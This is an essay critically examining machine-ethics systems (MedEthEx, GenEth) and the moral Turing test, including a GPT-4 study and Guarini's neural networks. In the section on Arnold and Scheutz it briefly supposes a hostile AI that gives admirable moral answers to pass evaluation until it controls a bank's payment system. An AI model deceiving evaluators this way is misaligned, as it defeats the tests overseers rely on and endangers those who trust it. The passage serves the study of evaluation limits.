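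In an invented case, a woman refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour. The vaccine would spare her a moderately nasty illness but would not otherwise improve her life. Trying again to persuade her scores (1, 0, −1) and accepting her refusal scores (−1, 0, 1), so the difference in favour of trying again is (2, 0, −2). This satisfies the harm clause, which requires at least 1 for nonmaleficence (here 2) and at least −2 for autonomy (here −2). The opposite difference, (−2, 0, 2), satisfies no clause because autonomy is below 3, nonmaleficence is below −1, and neither nonmaleficence nor beneficence is high enough for the last two clauses, so the program recommends trying again.

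### How much the program had to generalise

Anderson and colleagues report that the rule learned from four cases gives the correct answer in the remaining fourteen, and they regard this as support for their method. A calculation from the published table shows that most of those fourteen answers follow from the training cases without any learning, which makes the result less impressive.

If it is right to accept the refusal of the man who will probably die, it must also be right to accept an equally autonomous refusal when less is at stake. In general, dominance settles a new case if every duty favours the right action at least as strongly as it did in one of the training cases. Three of the training cases settle twelve of the fourteen new cases this way. The infection case settles the other eight fully autonomous refusals. The virus case settles the one in which the refusal is less autonomous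 and nothing is at stake. The cancer case settles three in which both harm and benefit are at stake and at least one of them is severe.

The other two cases have the same form as the vaccine case. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is no benefit to lose, but the patient faces moderate harm in one and severe harm in the other. If trying again is right for moderate harm, it is also right for severe harm, so the program had to extrapolate on only one question.

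The training cases don't settle that question, because a different rule fits all four equally well: accept every fully autonomous refusal, and otherwise try again only if the differences for harm and benefit add up to at least 4. The total is 4 in the cancer and surgery cases and 2 in the virus case, as required. In the vaccine case it is also 2, so this rule would recommend accepting the refusal.

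MedEthEx gave the other answer because of how its learner chooses between rules. To separate the cancer patient from the virus patient, the learner had to set a minimum for harm but not for benefit, and the team says their implementation favors rules that restrict as few duties as possible. So the clause covers patients who have no benefit to lose, even though no training case included such a patient.

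The team concludes that the learned principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, because any harm justifies trying again, while a loss of benefit must be severe to do so. Yet the alternative rule treats harm and benefit alike and still fits the training data. The evidence that harm counts for more is the ethicists' answer to cases like the woman's. The learned principle gives the same answer, but the program could not have derived it from the training data, and one correct choice between two options is weak evidence that the method can find moral principles.

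### Why fixed weights do not work

It would have been simpler to give each duty a fixed weight and recommend the action with the higher total. The team says that linear weights cannot express the relations between the duties, and the training table is enough to prove it for their scales. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The right action gets the higher total in all four cases only if

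- 3a > 4(n + b), for the man with the infection
- n + b > a, for the man with cancer
- a > b, for the man with the virus
- 2b > a, for the man with the growth.

The infection and cancer cases together require 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. The virus and surgery cases together require 2b > a > b, which is possible only if b is positive. Since a is larger than b, a must also be positive, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

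The counsellor's program had a similar problem because it relied on subtraction, which could not make a grave danger decisive. MedEthEx avoids this by using separate clauses. A fully autonomous refusal satisfies the autonomy clause regardless of how much harm and benefit are at stake, but a moderate harm can outweigh a slightly less autonomous refusal.

But the proof depends on the numbers the team chose. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only 1 point more than accepting a doubtful one, although the moral difference is large. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, the weights n = 4, b = 2 and a = 3 would reproduce all eighteen answers. (Harm and benefit can contribute at most 4 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 24 against such a refusal, and autonomy contributes 3 × 9 = 27.) So the proof does not rule out weighing as a model of moral reasoning, and some researchers still pursue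 it. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit combine machine learning with a philosophical account in which the weights of the reasons bearing on an action determine whether it is required, permitted or forbidden. The main advantage of the clauses is that a doctor can read them and see that nothing outweighs a fully autonomous refusal, which would be harder to see from an 8 in a table.

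### The judgments behind the numbers

MedEthEx asks its users questions about the case and converts their answers into scores, using knowledge that the team obtained from ethicists. This should make different users more consistent, but they still have to answer the hardest question themselves, which is whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. If the man with the infection refuses treatment because of religious conviction, his decision is fully autonomous and the program recommends accepting it. If he refuses out of irrational fear, the autonomy difference drops from 3 to 2 and the program recommends trying again to change his mind. A nurse who doesn't share his religion may find it difficult to tell conviction from fear, and the learned rule can't help her because it uses her answer as input.

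The cancer case shows how much can depend on the coding. Refusing chemotherapy will shorten the patient's life by a few months. The team counts this both as a harm, because he will die sooner, and as a lost benefit, because he will miss the chance of a longer life, but these look like the same months. If the months counted only as a lost benefit, the cancer patient would have the same scores as the virus patient, for whom the right answer is the opposite, and no rule could satisfy both cases. If they counted only as a harm, the program would have had a training case just like the vaccine case and would not have needed to extrapolate.

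When two cases have the same scores but ethicists answer them differently, Anderson and Anderson infer that the representation must be missing something, such as a further duty or a finer scale. They planned a program that would ask ethicists for the missing feature, and later built one, GenEth. This is a sensible response, and it treats the scores as part of the theory being tested, as reflective equilibrium should. It also means that each of the eighteen cases is a combination of scores, which may cover patients whom ethicists would want to treat differently.

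### First step, solved problem or ethical machine

In the abstract of *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) call an adviser of this kind "a useful first step" towards machines that are sensitive to ethical issues in health care. Their article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* concludes that the problem of finding a decision procedure for several prima facie duties can be solved "at least in a constrained domain". It then claims more broadly that "you can train a machine to make ethical decisions" and that machines can help people to codify their principles.

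The modest description is fair. The team gave practical reasons for starting with an adviser: it serves a small group of users in a limited set of situations, and people can supply the data it lacks and decide disputed cases. The article doesn't report a trial with doctors or nurses, so it gives no evidence that MedEthEx works as a tool, but the team didn't say it was ready for use in hospitals.

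The claim about a constrained domain is also true, provided the domain is the eighteen combinations of scores. Wallach called the program "quite a lovely, little logical system" and added that it inhabits "a very confined ethical universe" (Wallach counted sixteen cases, but there are eighteen). A printed table with eighteen rows would settle every case just as well, so the rule is more useful than the table only if it explains the answers or extends to new cases. It does offer a short, readable explanation, but it extends less well to new cases.

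Outside the eighteen cases, the rule can rank an action above one that is better on all three duties. Suppose one action is worse than another by 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy. The low-stakes clause requires differences of at least −1, −3 and −1, so the rule ranks the worse action above the better one. The better action's differences of 1, 3 and 1 also meet these minimums, so the rule ranks each action above the other, which violates the team's own consistency requirement. The team acknowledged that the region covered by this clause was somewhat speculative and meant to correct it when a counterexample turned up. But they could have excluded such results in advance by constraining the learner never to prefer an action that is worse on every duty. The program is still a valid proof of concept, because the fault lies outside its stated limits. However, the fault makes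 it risky to use the rule in another setting without checking it, and the team planned to try it on other dilemmas with the same three duties.

Anderson and Anderson also claimed a philosophical discovery. They wrote that the learned principle was implicit in the ethicists' judgments but that nobody had stated it before. The exact wording may well be new, but the general idea is older. Joel Feinberg and other philosophers had long defended soft paternalism, the view that interfering with someone for his own good is justified only when his choice is not really voluntary. MedEthEx adds a threshold for harm and another for benefit, both of which depend on the team's scales.

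Whether MedEthEx shows that a machine can "make ethical decisions" depends on what such a decision includes. The program can classify a case once somebody has described it in the right terms, but it cannot detect that a patient is depressed. In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson was asked whether a finite set of principles could ever be enough. She again pointed to limited domains, and Michael Anderson added that the total number of morally relevant features is probably not infinite. That may be right, but a finite number can still be very large. Three duties allow 729 combinations of differences, while Ross's seven would allow nearly 4.8 million. Dominance would settle many of these, but the ethicists would still have to agree on many more than four cases.

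### Does the method respect autonomy?

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object to how the Andersons represent autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this would raise its share price and benefit ten thousand people. If each beneficiary counts for 1, they argue, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to protect her. If only one person benefited, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

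MedEthEx doesn't add up its scores, so this objection has less force against it than against a program that does. In the infection case, the scores total 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, so addition would favor trying again, the wrong answer to one of the program's own training cases. The autonomy clause ignores the amount of benefit. The team also counted the number of people affected when setting the level of a duty, so even ten thousand beneficiaries could raise the score for benefit only to 2.

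A related objection does apply, which is that the rule lets nothing outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. This makes respecting such a refusal an absolute duty, although Ross's duties are supposed to give way to stronger ones. The problem matters little in the original dilemma, where the patient risks only his own health. But suppose that a man with infectious tuberculosis fully understands his condition and refuses treatment. The scales for harm and benefit cover only the patient, so the scores leave out the danger to his neighbours. Even if the scores included that danger, the autonomy clause would still require the doctor to accept his decision without trying to change his mind.

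Hooker and Kim also define autonomy differently. They say that one agent violates another's autonomy by interfering with that person's plans of action, and that going against someone's preferences is not enough. They apply this to EthEl, a reminder system for elderly patients in which the Andersons reused the rule learned by MedEthEx. EthEl has to decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying someone violates the patient's autonomy, unless it leads to something like the loss of privileges she had planned to use. By the same reasoning, a doctor who asks a patient to reconsider would not usually violate the patient's autonomy either, and MedEthEx would have much less of a dilemma to resolve. The Andersons could reply that a sick person may experience repeated persuasion as pressure. I think this is the better view of a hospital, where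 patients depend on the people trying to persuade them, but the scores can't establish it.

### Can ethicists' intuitions be the standard?

MedEthEx treats ethicists' judgments as correct answers, which Hooker and Kim question. Experiments have found that irrelevant details of a situation can change people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite examines whether ethicists act according to their beliefs, and an ethicist may judge a case well and still behave badly. They also point out that people want autonomous machines partly because human judgment is unreliable, which makes it odd to train the machines on it.

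In the discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson answers that ethics has experts like any other academic subject, and that people overlook this because everyone makes ethical decisions daily. The analogy would be more convincing if there were an independent way to check the experts. Test results can show that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong, but the Andersons have no comparable check on an ethicist's verdict about the cancer patient. The same sources supplied both MedEthEx's training answers and the standard for judging it on the other fourteen cases. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) also reports that its medical reasoner, which combines moral duties with utilitarianism, matches the analysis of expert ethicists. Such a match shows that a program has captured the experts' view, which is valuable if the experts are right.

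Ethicists also disagree with each other. Anderson and Anderson reply that disputes over issues such as abortion distract people from the wide agreement on others, such as slavery, and that coding a disputed case may at least reveal what the dispute is about. Hooker and Kim object that keeping machines out of disputed domains is not enough, because a machine may face a disputed choice anyway, and not choosing is also a choice. This problem is serious for a robot that acts on its own but minor for MedEthEx, which can return the question to the doctor.

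Hooker and Kim instead propose deriving rules from requirements of rational consistency, so that people contribute only factual judgments. But they do not analyse the concept of interference, and they assume it is clear enough in practice. Someone must still decide whether a third attempt to persuade a frightened patient interferes with his plans, and that seems hard to do without something very like a moral intuition.

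### Are the exceptions really needed?

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, defend utilitarianism, which the Andersons gave up along with Jeremy. The Andersons prefer Ross partly because his duties allow "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock accuse them of begging the question, because utilitarians dispute whether those exceptions are justified.

The accusation is partly right. The team rejected Jeremy because utilitarianism conflicts with ethicists' intuitions, then judged MedEthEx by its agreement with such intuitions. A utilitarian who thinks the intuitions are mistaken has no reason to accept either judgment. But the accusation concerns the choice of moral theory, not the technical claim that a program can learn a rule from cases on which its teachers agree.

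Lucas and Comstock also rely on intuitions more than their accusation suggests. They say that a moral theory should begin with considered judgments, and they recommend their own theory partly because it gives the intuitively correct answer in the Andersons' health-care case. Under that theory, an agent should choose an action whose expected welfare is good enough, even if it isn't the best possible. They imagine a future program, HedonMed, that starts with roughly the same judgments as EthEl and departs from them as it learns more about what makes people happy. When the program lacks the time or information to calculate, it follows ordinary moral rules.

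*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* is less reliable in its account of the existing system, EthEl. It describes EthEl as adding up the scores for the three duties, which the learned rule does not do, and at one point calls prima facie duties absolute, which is the opposite of what Ross meant. But it correctly observes that EthEl would never override a fully autonomous decision and that HedonMed occasionally would, because HedonMed counts control over one's own life as only one important part of welfare.

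The two approaches could therefore give different advice about the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds. MedEthEx's advice is that the doctor should accept his decision, even though he will probably die. HedonMed would have to estimate how happy he would be if he lived, how much abandoning his beliefs would distress him, and how his family would feel, and its advice might well be that she should keep trying to change his mind. Training MedEthEx on more cases would not settle which advice is right, because the ethicists who supply the answers would already have chosen between the two approaches.

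## GenEth and the moral Turing test: agreement with people as the standard

MedEthEx's agreement with the ethicists who trained it shows little about whether anyone else would accept its advice. Michael and Susan Anderson later built a more general program, GenEth, and compared its answers with those of ethicists outside the project. They called this comparison an Ethical Turing Test, adapting the moral Turing test that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000.

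### The moral Turing test and its comparative version

In the test that Alan Turing invented in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a computer pretending to be human, and has to work out which is which (Proudfoot, 2024, *The Turing Test*). The simplest moral Turing test restricts the conversation to morality. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot identify it more often than by chance. The test is attractive for machine ethics because nobody has to decide first which moral theory is correct.

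A test based on conversation favours machines that talk well, and a machine could behave decently without being able to explain itself. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a version based on actions, which Allen and colleagues quoted in their 2006 article. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with nothing to indicate which is which. The machine again fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance.

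Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with this themselves. Humans often behave badly, so being indistinguishable from them may be too low a standard. A machine may also fail because it behaves better than people. If one of two agents returns every lost wallet with the cash still inside, an interrogator who knows how people behave will guess that it is the machine. They therefore proposed a comparative version in which the interrogator decides which agent acted more morally. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

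If the interrogator only counts wins, a machine that behaves better than the human in nineteen pairs and leaves a child to drown in the twentieth will pass easily. In *Issues in robot ethics*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) describe a stricter aim for the comparative test, which is to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. They want robots to outperform humans, since a robot that only matched people would be just as fallible. But they also expect that people will always be able to find special cases, outside the context its designers had in mind, in which a system fails. The strict test is therefore usable only if somebody first decides which situations it covers.

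Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the various versions of the test measure how well an agent converses, whereas morality is mainly about what it does. This objection is fair to the conversational version but less fair to the version about actions, although the interrogator in that version still depends on whoever writes the descriptions of the actions. For example, "The robot left the patient alone for an hour" could describe respect for privacy or neglect.

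### How GenEth builds its list of duties

Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth as a tool for developing ethical principles. Unlike MedEthEx, which had three duties and fixed scales from the start, GenEth starts with no duties. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time, specifying for each which action is right, which features matter and how strongly each action shows them. GenEth infers duties to maximise features that the right action has and to minimise features that it lacks. It then learns a rule from the differences between the two actions' duty scores, as MedEthEx did.

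GenEth's main novelty is how it handles cases that clash. One of its dilemmas is whether a car should take over from a driver who is speeding, not staying in lane or about to hit something. In one case the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the right answer is to leave the driver in control. In another the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over.

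Suppose the ethicist has recorded only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping to the speed limit, and scores each as 1 or −1. In both cases, taking over scores −1 for autonomy and 1 for speed, and leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. The cases have the same scores but opposite answers, a contradiction GenEth can detect. Unless one of the answers is wrong, the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a scale.

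The Andersons' scoring of the two cases does both. The numbers in brackets are the scores for autonomy, speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, in that order.

| Driver | Right action | Scores for taking over | Scores for leaving the driver in control | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding to a hospital | Leave in control | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | (2, −2, 2) |
| Greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | (−1, 2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, 4, 0) |

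From six driving cases, GenEth learned a rule with five clauses. Let ΔC, ΔL, ΔA, ΔS and ΔH be the differences in preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. As with MedEthEx, satisfying one clause is enough (the names are again not in the original):

- Lane clause: ΔL ≥ 1
- Collision clause: ΔC ≥ 1
- Harm clause: ΔH ≥ 1
- Speed clause: ΔS ≥ 1 and ΔH ≥ −1
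- Autonomy clause: ΔL ≥ −1 and ΔA ≥ −1 and ΔS ≥ −1 and ΔH ≥ −1

The speed clause distinguishes between the two speeding drivers. When the driver has no excuse, taking over scores 4 higher on speed than not taking over and the same on harm, which satisfies the clause. When the driver is on the way to the hospital, taking over scores 2 higher on speed but 2 lower on harm, which doesn't satisfy it.

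GenEth also records which cases each clause covers, so a car that used the rule could output both a principle and a precedent to justify a decision. This resembles adding SIROCCO's use of precedents to MedEthEx's use of principles.

But GenEth can detect a clash only between cases that somebody has entered. None of the six cases involved mild speeding, so nothing in them led the learner to set a high minimum for speed, and the rule doesn't account for how extreme the speeding is. If a driver slightly over the limit gets the same speed scores as the one on the way to hospital, the car should take over under this rule.

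### Twenty-eight questions for five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to produce rules for four dilemmas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists then answered 28 multiple-choice questions about these dilemmas. The Andersons counted how often the ethicists chose the same action as the program, whereas the original moral Turing test required someone to tell a machine from a human.

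The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. Anderson and Anderson call this result promising and see the majorities as evidence of a consensus.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The others agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the ethicist, the total is 95 out of 112, or 85%, only slightly lower than the 88% for all five.

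The claim about majorities is weakened much more. The five ethicists were unanimous on 17 questions, so their 17 disagreements with the program all concern the other 11. No question had more than two dissenters, so five questions must have had one dissenter and six must have had two (5 + 2 × 6 = 17). On those six, the vote was 3 to 2 with the project's ethicist in the majority, which means the four outsiders split evenly.

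The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. A 3–2 vote is hardly a consensus, so by that standard GenEth should perhaps have given no answer to about a fifth of the questions. The most disputed dilemma was the refusal of treatment. The Andersons respond that people are less likely to leave this dilemma to an autonomous system because it is ethically sensitive. That may be true, but they had chosen medical ethics for MedEthEx partly because they expected bioethicists to agree.

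Seventeen of the 28 questions were also training cases. These show whether outside ethicists share the judgments GenEth learned from, so they are useful here, although an evaluator would normally discard them. The eleven held-out questions test whether the rule extends to new cases. A combined score obscures both results because, by itself, it is consistent with the outsiders' agreement on the held-out questions being anywhere from 61% (27 of 44 answers) to 100%.

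How often the four outside ethicists agreed with one another can be calculated from the published totals, provided each question offered only the two actions that GenEth compares. Four people form six pairs. All six pairs agree on a unanimous question, three agree if there is one dissenter, and two agree if the group splits evenly. There were 17 unanimous questions, 5 with one dissenter and 6 even splits, so the pairs agreed 17 × 6 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 129 times out of 168, or 77%. The outsiders therefore agreed with GenEth (85%) somewhat more often than with each other, which is better evidence for the program than the 88% figure.

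However, GenEth gave the same answers as the project's ethicist, so the comparison with the outsiders measures how typical that ethicist's judgments are. Comparing the ethicist's own answers with theirs would give the same 85%. The best evidence that the program generalised is that it matched the ethicist on all eleven held-out questions. This is a good result, though the ethicist worked on the project and may have known how the program's rules treated such cases.

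Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the score by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. But drawing attention to a patient's irrational fear also suggests to the ethicist that the fear matters. Agreement might then rise because the wording had imposed the program's description of the case on the ethicists, much as Truth-Teller depended on the person who encoded its stories. Asking the ethicists about the program's reasons would have been more useful, and Moor would have considered those reasons better evidence than its decisions.

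### In what sense the rules were "verified"

*GenEth* claims in its abstract that the Ethical Turing Test "verified" the principles. Engineers normally use this word when they have shown, by proof or exhaustive checking, that a system meets a stated specification. The driving rule does pass such a check against its six training cases. When we put in the scores, the right action always satisfies at least one clause and the wrong action never does. The ethicists' answers are more like a small survey, because they answered only eight questions about driving, while the scales for driving allow 18,225 combinations of differences.

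A survey of this size can miss a serious fault. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into the empty next lane. The car could take over and steer back into its own lane, towards the child. Compared with leaving the driver in control, taking over scores 2 higher on staying in lane, 2 lower on autonomy and 4 lower on preventing harm. Taking over satisfies the lane clause, which has no condition about harm, and leaving the driver in control satisfies the harm clause. The rule therefore prefers each action to the other, and GenEth treats them as equally good, even though the car hits the child in one case and not in the other.

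No ethicist would accept that, but none of the eight driving questions involves a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety. A person who reads the rule can find the fault in a minute. The case is within the rule's scope because the dilemma explicitly includes drivers who do not stay in lane.

Anderson and Anderson warned that the rule does not cover everything an assisted driving system would have to do, and that more cases would probably refine it. This is a reasonable defence of GenEth as a tool for ethicists, who could enter the swerving driver as a seventh case, but a poor defence of the claim to have verified the rule.

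### The case against imitation

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that passing such a test is insufficient for an ethical evaluation of an autonomous system. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine passes a moral Turing test if its answers or reported actions look like a human's.
2. It can achieve this by deceiving the judge, by reasoning badly but reaching the usual answer, or by imitating people when it could do better than they do.
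3. So a pass does not establish how the machine reasons or how it will behave in situations outside the test.
4. People who rely on an autonomous system need some assurance about both.

The description in step 1 fits the original test better than the comparative version. A judge who looks for the better action will not reward a machine for copying human failings. But this judge still sees only the machine's answers or actions, so the machine could still be deceptive or reason badly.

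Deception is the most worrying possibility in step 2. A hostile machine that wants control of a bank's payment system and understands human morality very well has every reason to give thoughtful, considerate answers until it gets control. The better it understands what people admire, the more easily it will pass. GenEth has no aims of its own, so it poses no such danger, but it does illustrate step 3. It agreed with most ethicists on every question, even though its driving rule gave a child's life no more weight than staying in lane.

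How much assurance step 4 requires depends on the use. A car that takes over in a fraction of a second needs a great deal. An ethicist who uses GenEth to explore a dilemma needs less, because they can notice a strange recommendation and add another case.

Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, which means designing a system so that its decisions are transparent and rest on explicitly represented norms. An inspector could then check the reasoning as well as the results. This would have helped with the lane clause, but only if the inspector also knew that protecting a child matters more than staying in lane. Exhaustive methods such as model checking can show that a car always obeys a norm, but if the norm is to stay in lane no matter what, a car that obeys it could still kill someone. Somebody has to judge whether the norms are right, and the agreement of thoughtful people is some of the best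 evidence available.

### Bohn's defence and Proudfoot's reply

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn disagrees with Arnold and Scheutz. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the test as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally, meaning that passing is enough but a machine that fails might also be acting morally. His view therefore allows for the machine that gives itself away by returning every wallet, though the hostile machine is still a problem because it passes.

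Gerdes and Øhrstrøm suggest as a possible defence that we call a woman generous because she acts generously, and that performance is all we have to go on when we judge people or robots. That is roughly true of people, but we can also judge GenEth by its rule, which anyone can read. They also acknowledge that Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and that Kant cared about the reasons for an action. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers does the right thing, but Kant would not give him moral credit for it.

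Bohn's claim is about acting morally, so he could say that the hostile machine acts morally as long as it behaves well. But that doesn't help the bank much, because it needs to know what the machine will do once it controls the payments.

Bohn doesn't think convincing behaviour is always enough. In the University of Agder's *Skeptical about conscious machines*, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor playing Hamlet, who does not become Hamlet. If a machine without consciousness could pass the moral Turing test, his defence of the test requires that acting morally does not depend on consciousness. This is plausible for some actions, since an actor who gives real money to a real beggar during a play has helped the beggar, whatever the actor's role. It is much less plausible for an apology, which seems worth little if whoever makes it feels no regret.

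Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test", and Bohn (2025) answered her in the three-page *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. The contrast in her title matters for Bohn's position because a moral test can lose much of what makes Turing's test demanding. Turing introduced his test with a three-person game, which Proudfoot describes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room to find out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. The interrogator can choose the questions and has an ally. A judge who reads a fixed set of answers has neither advantage, so a pass is weaker evidence.

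A moral Turing test that keeps Turing's conversational format can also penalise honesty, because the computer has to pretend to be human and loses if it admits to being a machine. The version with anonymous descriptions of actions avoids this, since nobody has to pretend.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. Antipov (2025) reviews several variants of the test in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*. He considers it useful for showing that a system is ethically safe, but does not treat a pass as proof. His reasons for doubt include imitation, AI's lack of understanding and the risk of software errors. His view is more cautious than Bohn's and seems right for any machine that might behave differently outside the test.

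One of the variants Antipov discusses measures a machine's moral standing rather than its moral judgment. *The Turing triage test* starts from a dilemma in which someone can save only one of two human lives, and replaces one of the people with an artificial intelligence. If the choice is still a real moral dilemma, the machine has a moral standing comparable to a human's. Like many people, a machine could have that standing and still give terrible moral advice.

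A test also risks changing what people mean by a moral word. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* observes that a phone can be smart without being thoughtful or wise. "Ethical" might lose some of its meaning in the same way if it came to mean "passes the test". The Andersons described their Ethical Turing Test as a way to find out whether the term "ethical" can apply to a machine. But they measured agreement with five people, and it would be clearer to call it that.

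### A model that people preferred and still recognised

Critics can inspect GenEth's driving rule because it is only a few lines long. A large language model contains no such list of norms, so researchers rely more on testing its answers. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave both the original and the comparative test to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

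The researchers first asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They kept the highest-rated student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer to the same question. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters to keep its answers from being much longer than the students'.

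In the comparative test, 286 American adults read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten measures. They agreed more with these answers, found them more rational, and considered their author more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and a better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not clearly differ.

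The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest. On a scale from −10 (choosing GPT-4 in every pair) to 10 (choosing the student in every pair), the average for agreement was −2.1. Someone who agreed more with GPT-4 in six pairs and with the student in four would score −2.

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and asked the same people to identify it. On average, participants were right about 71% of the time, and 80% of them identified it correctly in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one with the same ten answers. Allen, Varner and Zinser had anticipated that the two tests could give different results, since people might recognise a machine because it was better.

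Aharoni and colleagues suggest that this may be what happened, but their results for the two kinds of act don't fit the explanation very well. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on the moral offences, yet identified them slightly more often on the breaches of convention (about 73% against 70%). If quality had been the main clue, we would expect the moral offences to have the higher rate. Style is a more likely clue. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and 70% of participants mentioned length as a difference. The same proportion mentioned word choice. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 to sound human, and they acknowledge that more people might have mistaken its answers for a human's if they had.

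The success in the comparative test is also limited. Almost everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong, so in such cases people were mostly comparing explanations of a verdict they already accepted. The student who discussed the robbery complained that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Readers may well find GPT-4's wording more impressive, but that isn't evidence that it would do better than the student on a hard case. Thomas and Hussain's objection also applies fully here, because GPT-4 only evaluated other people's actions.

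Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from an AI whose answers seem better than a human's. Participants rated their willingness to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they had rated GPT-4's answers highly when they didn't know the source, and people often read text online without knowing who or what wrote it. To find out whether the worry is justified, researchers would have to include some well-written bad advice among the answers and see how many readers notice.

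## Guarini's neural networks: a model built to test a philosophical thesis

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained small neural networks to sort cases of killing and letting die into permissible and impermissible. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired output for its examples. Guarini wanted to find out whether moral judgment needs general principles, and he did not intend the networks to give moral advice.

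Guarini distinguishes two motives for doing machine ethics. People with a practical motive want a machine for some application, such as a care robot with enough ethical sensitivity to deal with patients. People with a reflexive motive build a machine, or think about how one could be built, to understand ethics better. A person can have both, as the Andersons did. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), Guarini says his own motive is reflexive.

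### Can anyone learn right from wrong without principles?

Jonathan Dancy, the particularist who advised engineers to forget about principles, distinguishes two kinds of principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. An absolute principle against breaking promises makes every broken promise wrong, whatever else is true of it. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an action, but other features may outweigh it. Ross's prima facie duties are contributory principles.

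Dancy thinks morality depends on neither. His main reason is the particularist point, which he calls holism, that a feature's relevance varies from case to case. The same feature may even count against one action and in favour of another. An action's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged particularists to explain how anybody could learn the difference between right and wrong if wrong actions have no pattern in common. A child who had seen fifty wrong actions would seem to know nothing about the fifty-first. Dancy's reply, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), suggested that neural networks might show how such learning is possible. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of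 Reasons, and Coherences*, divides this suggestion into two parts, that a network might generalise from old cases to new ones and that it might do so without any general standards.

Dancy was not the only philosopher to turn to networks. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) had already used them to argue for the middle position that moral knowledge is general but does not consist of exceptionless rules. *Rules* later argued that a biological creature would need too many rules to find and apply the relevant ones in real time. This is a good objection to the idea that people consult a long list of rules, but it does not rule out that a network's weights contain something general that nobody has put into words, which is what Guarini looked for.

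### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini called his network the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Every training case also includes at least one motive or consequence, but some test cases have neither. "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible. If she kills him in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and saves many innocent lives, the killing is permissible.

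Each phrase has its own string of numbers, and the network receives a case one phrase at a time. When it receives "to make money", it must still have a trace of who did what to whom. A simple recurrent network keeps this trace by copying the values of its hidden units, which lie between input and output, to a set of context units after each phrase. The hidden units then process the next phrase together with the copy. The version in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. Guarini trained the output towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones.

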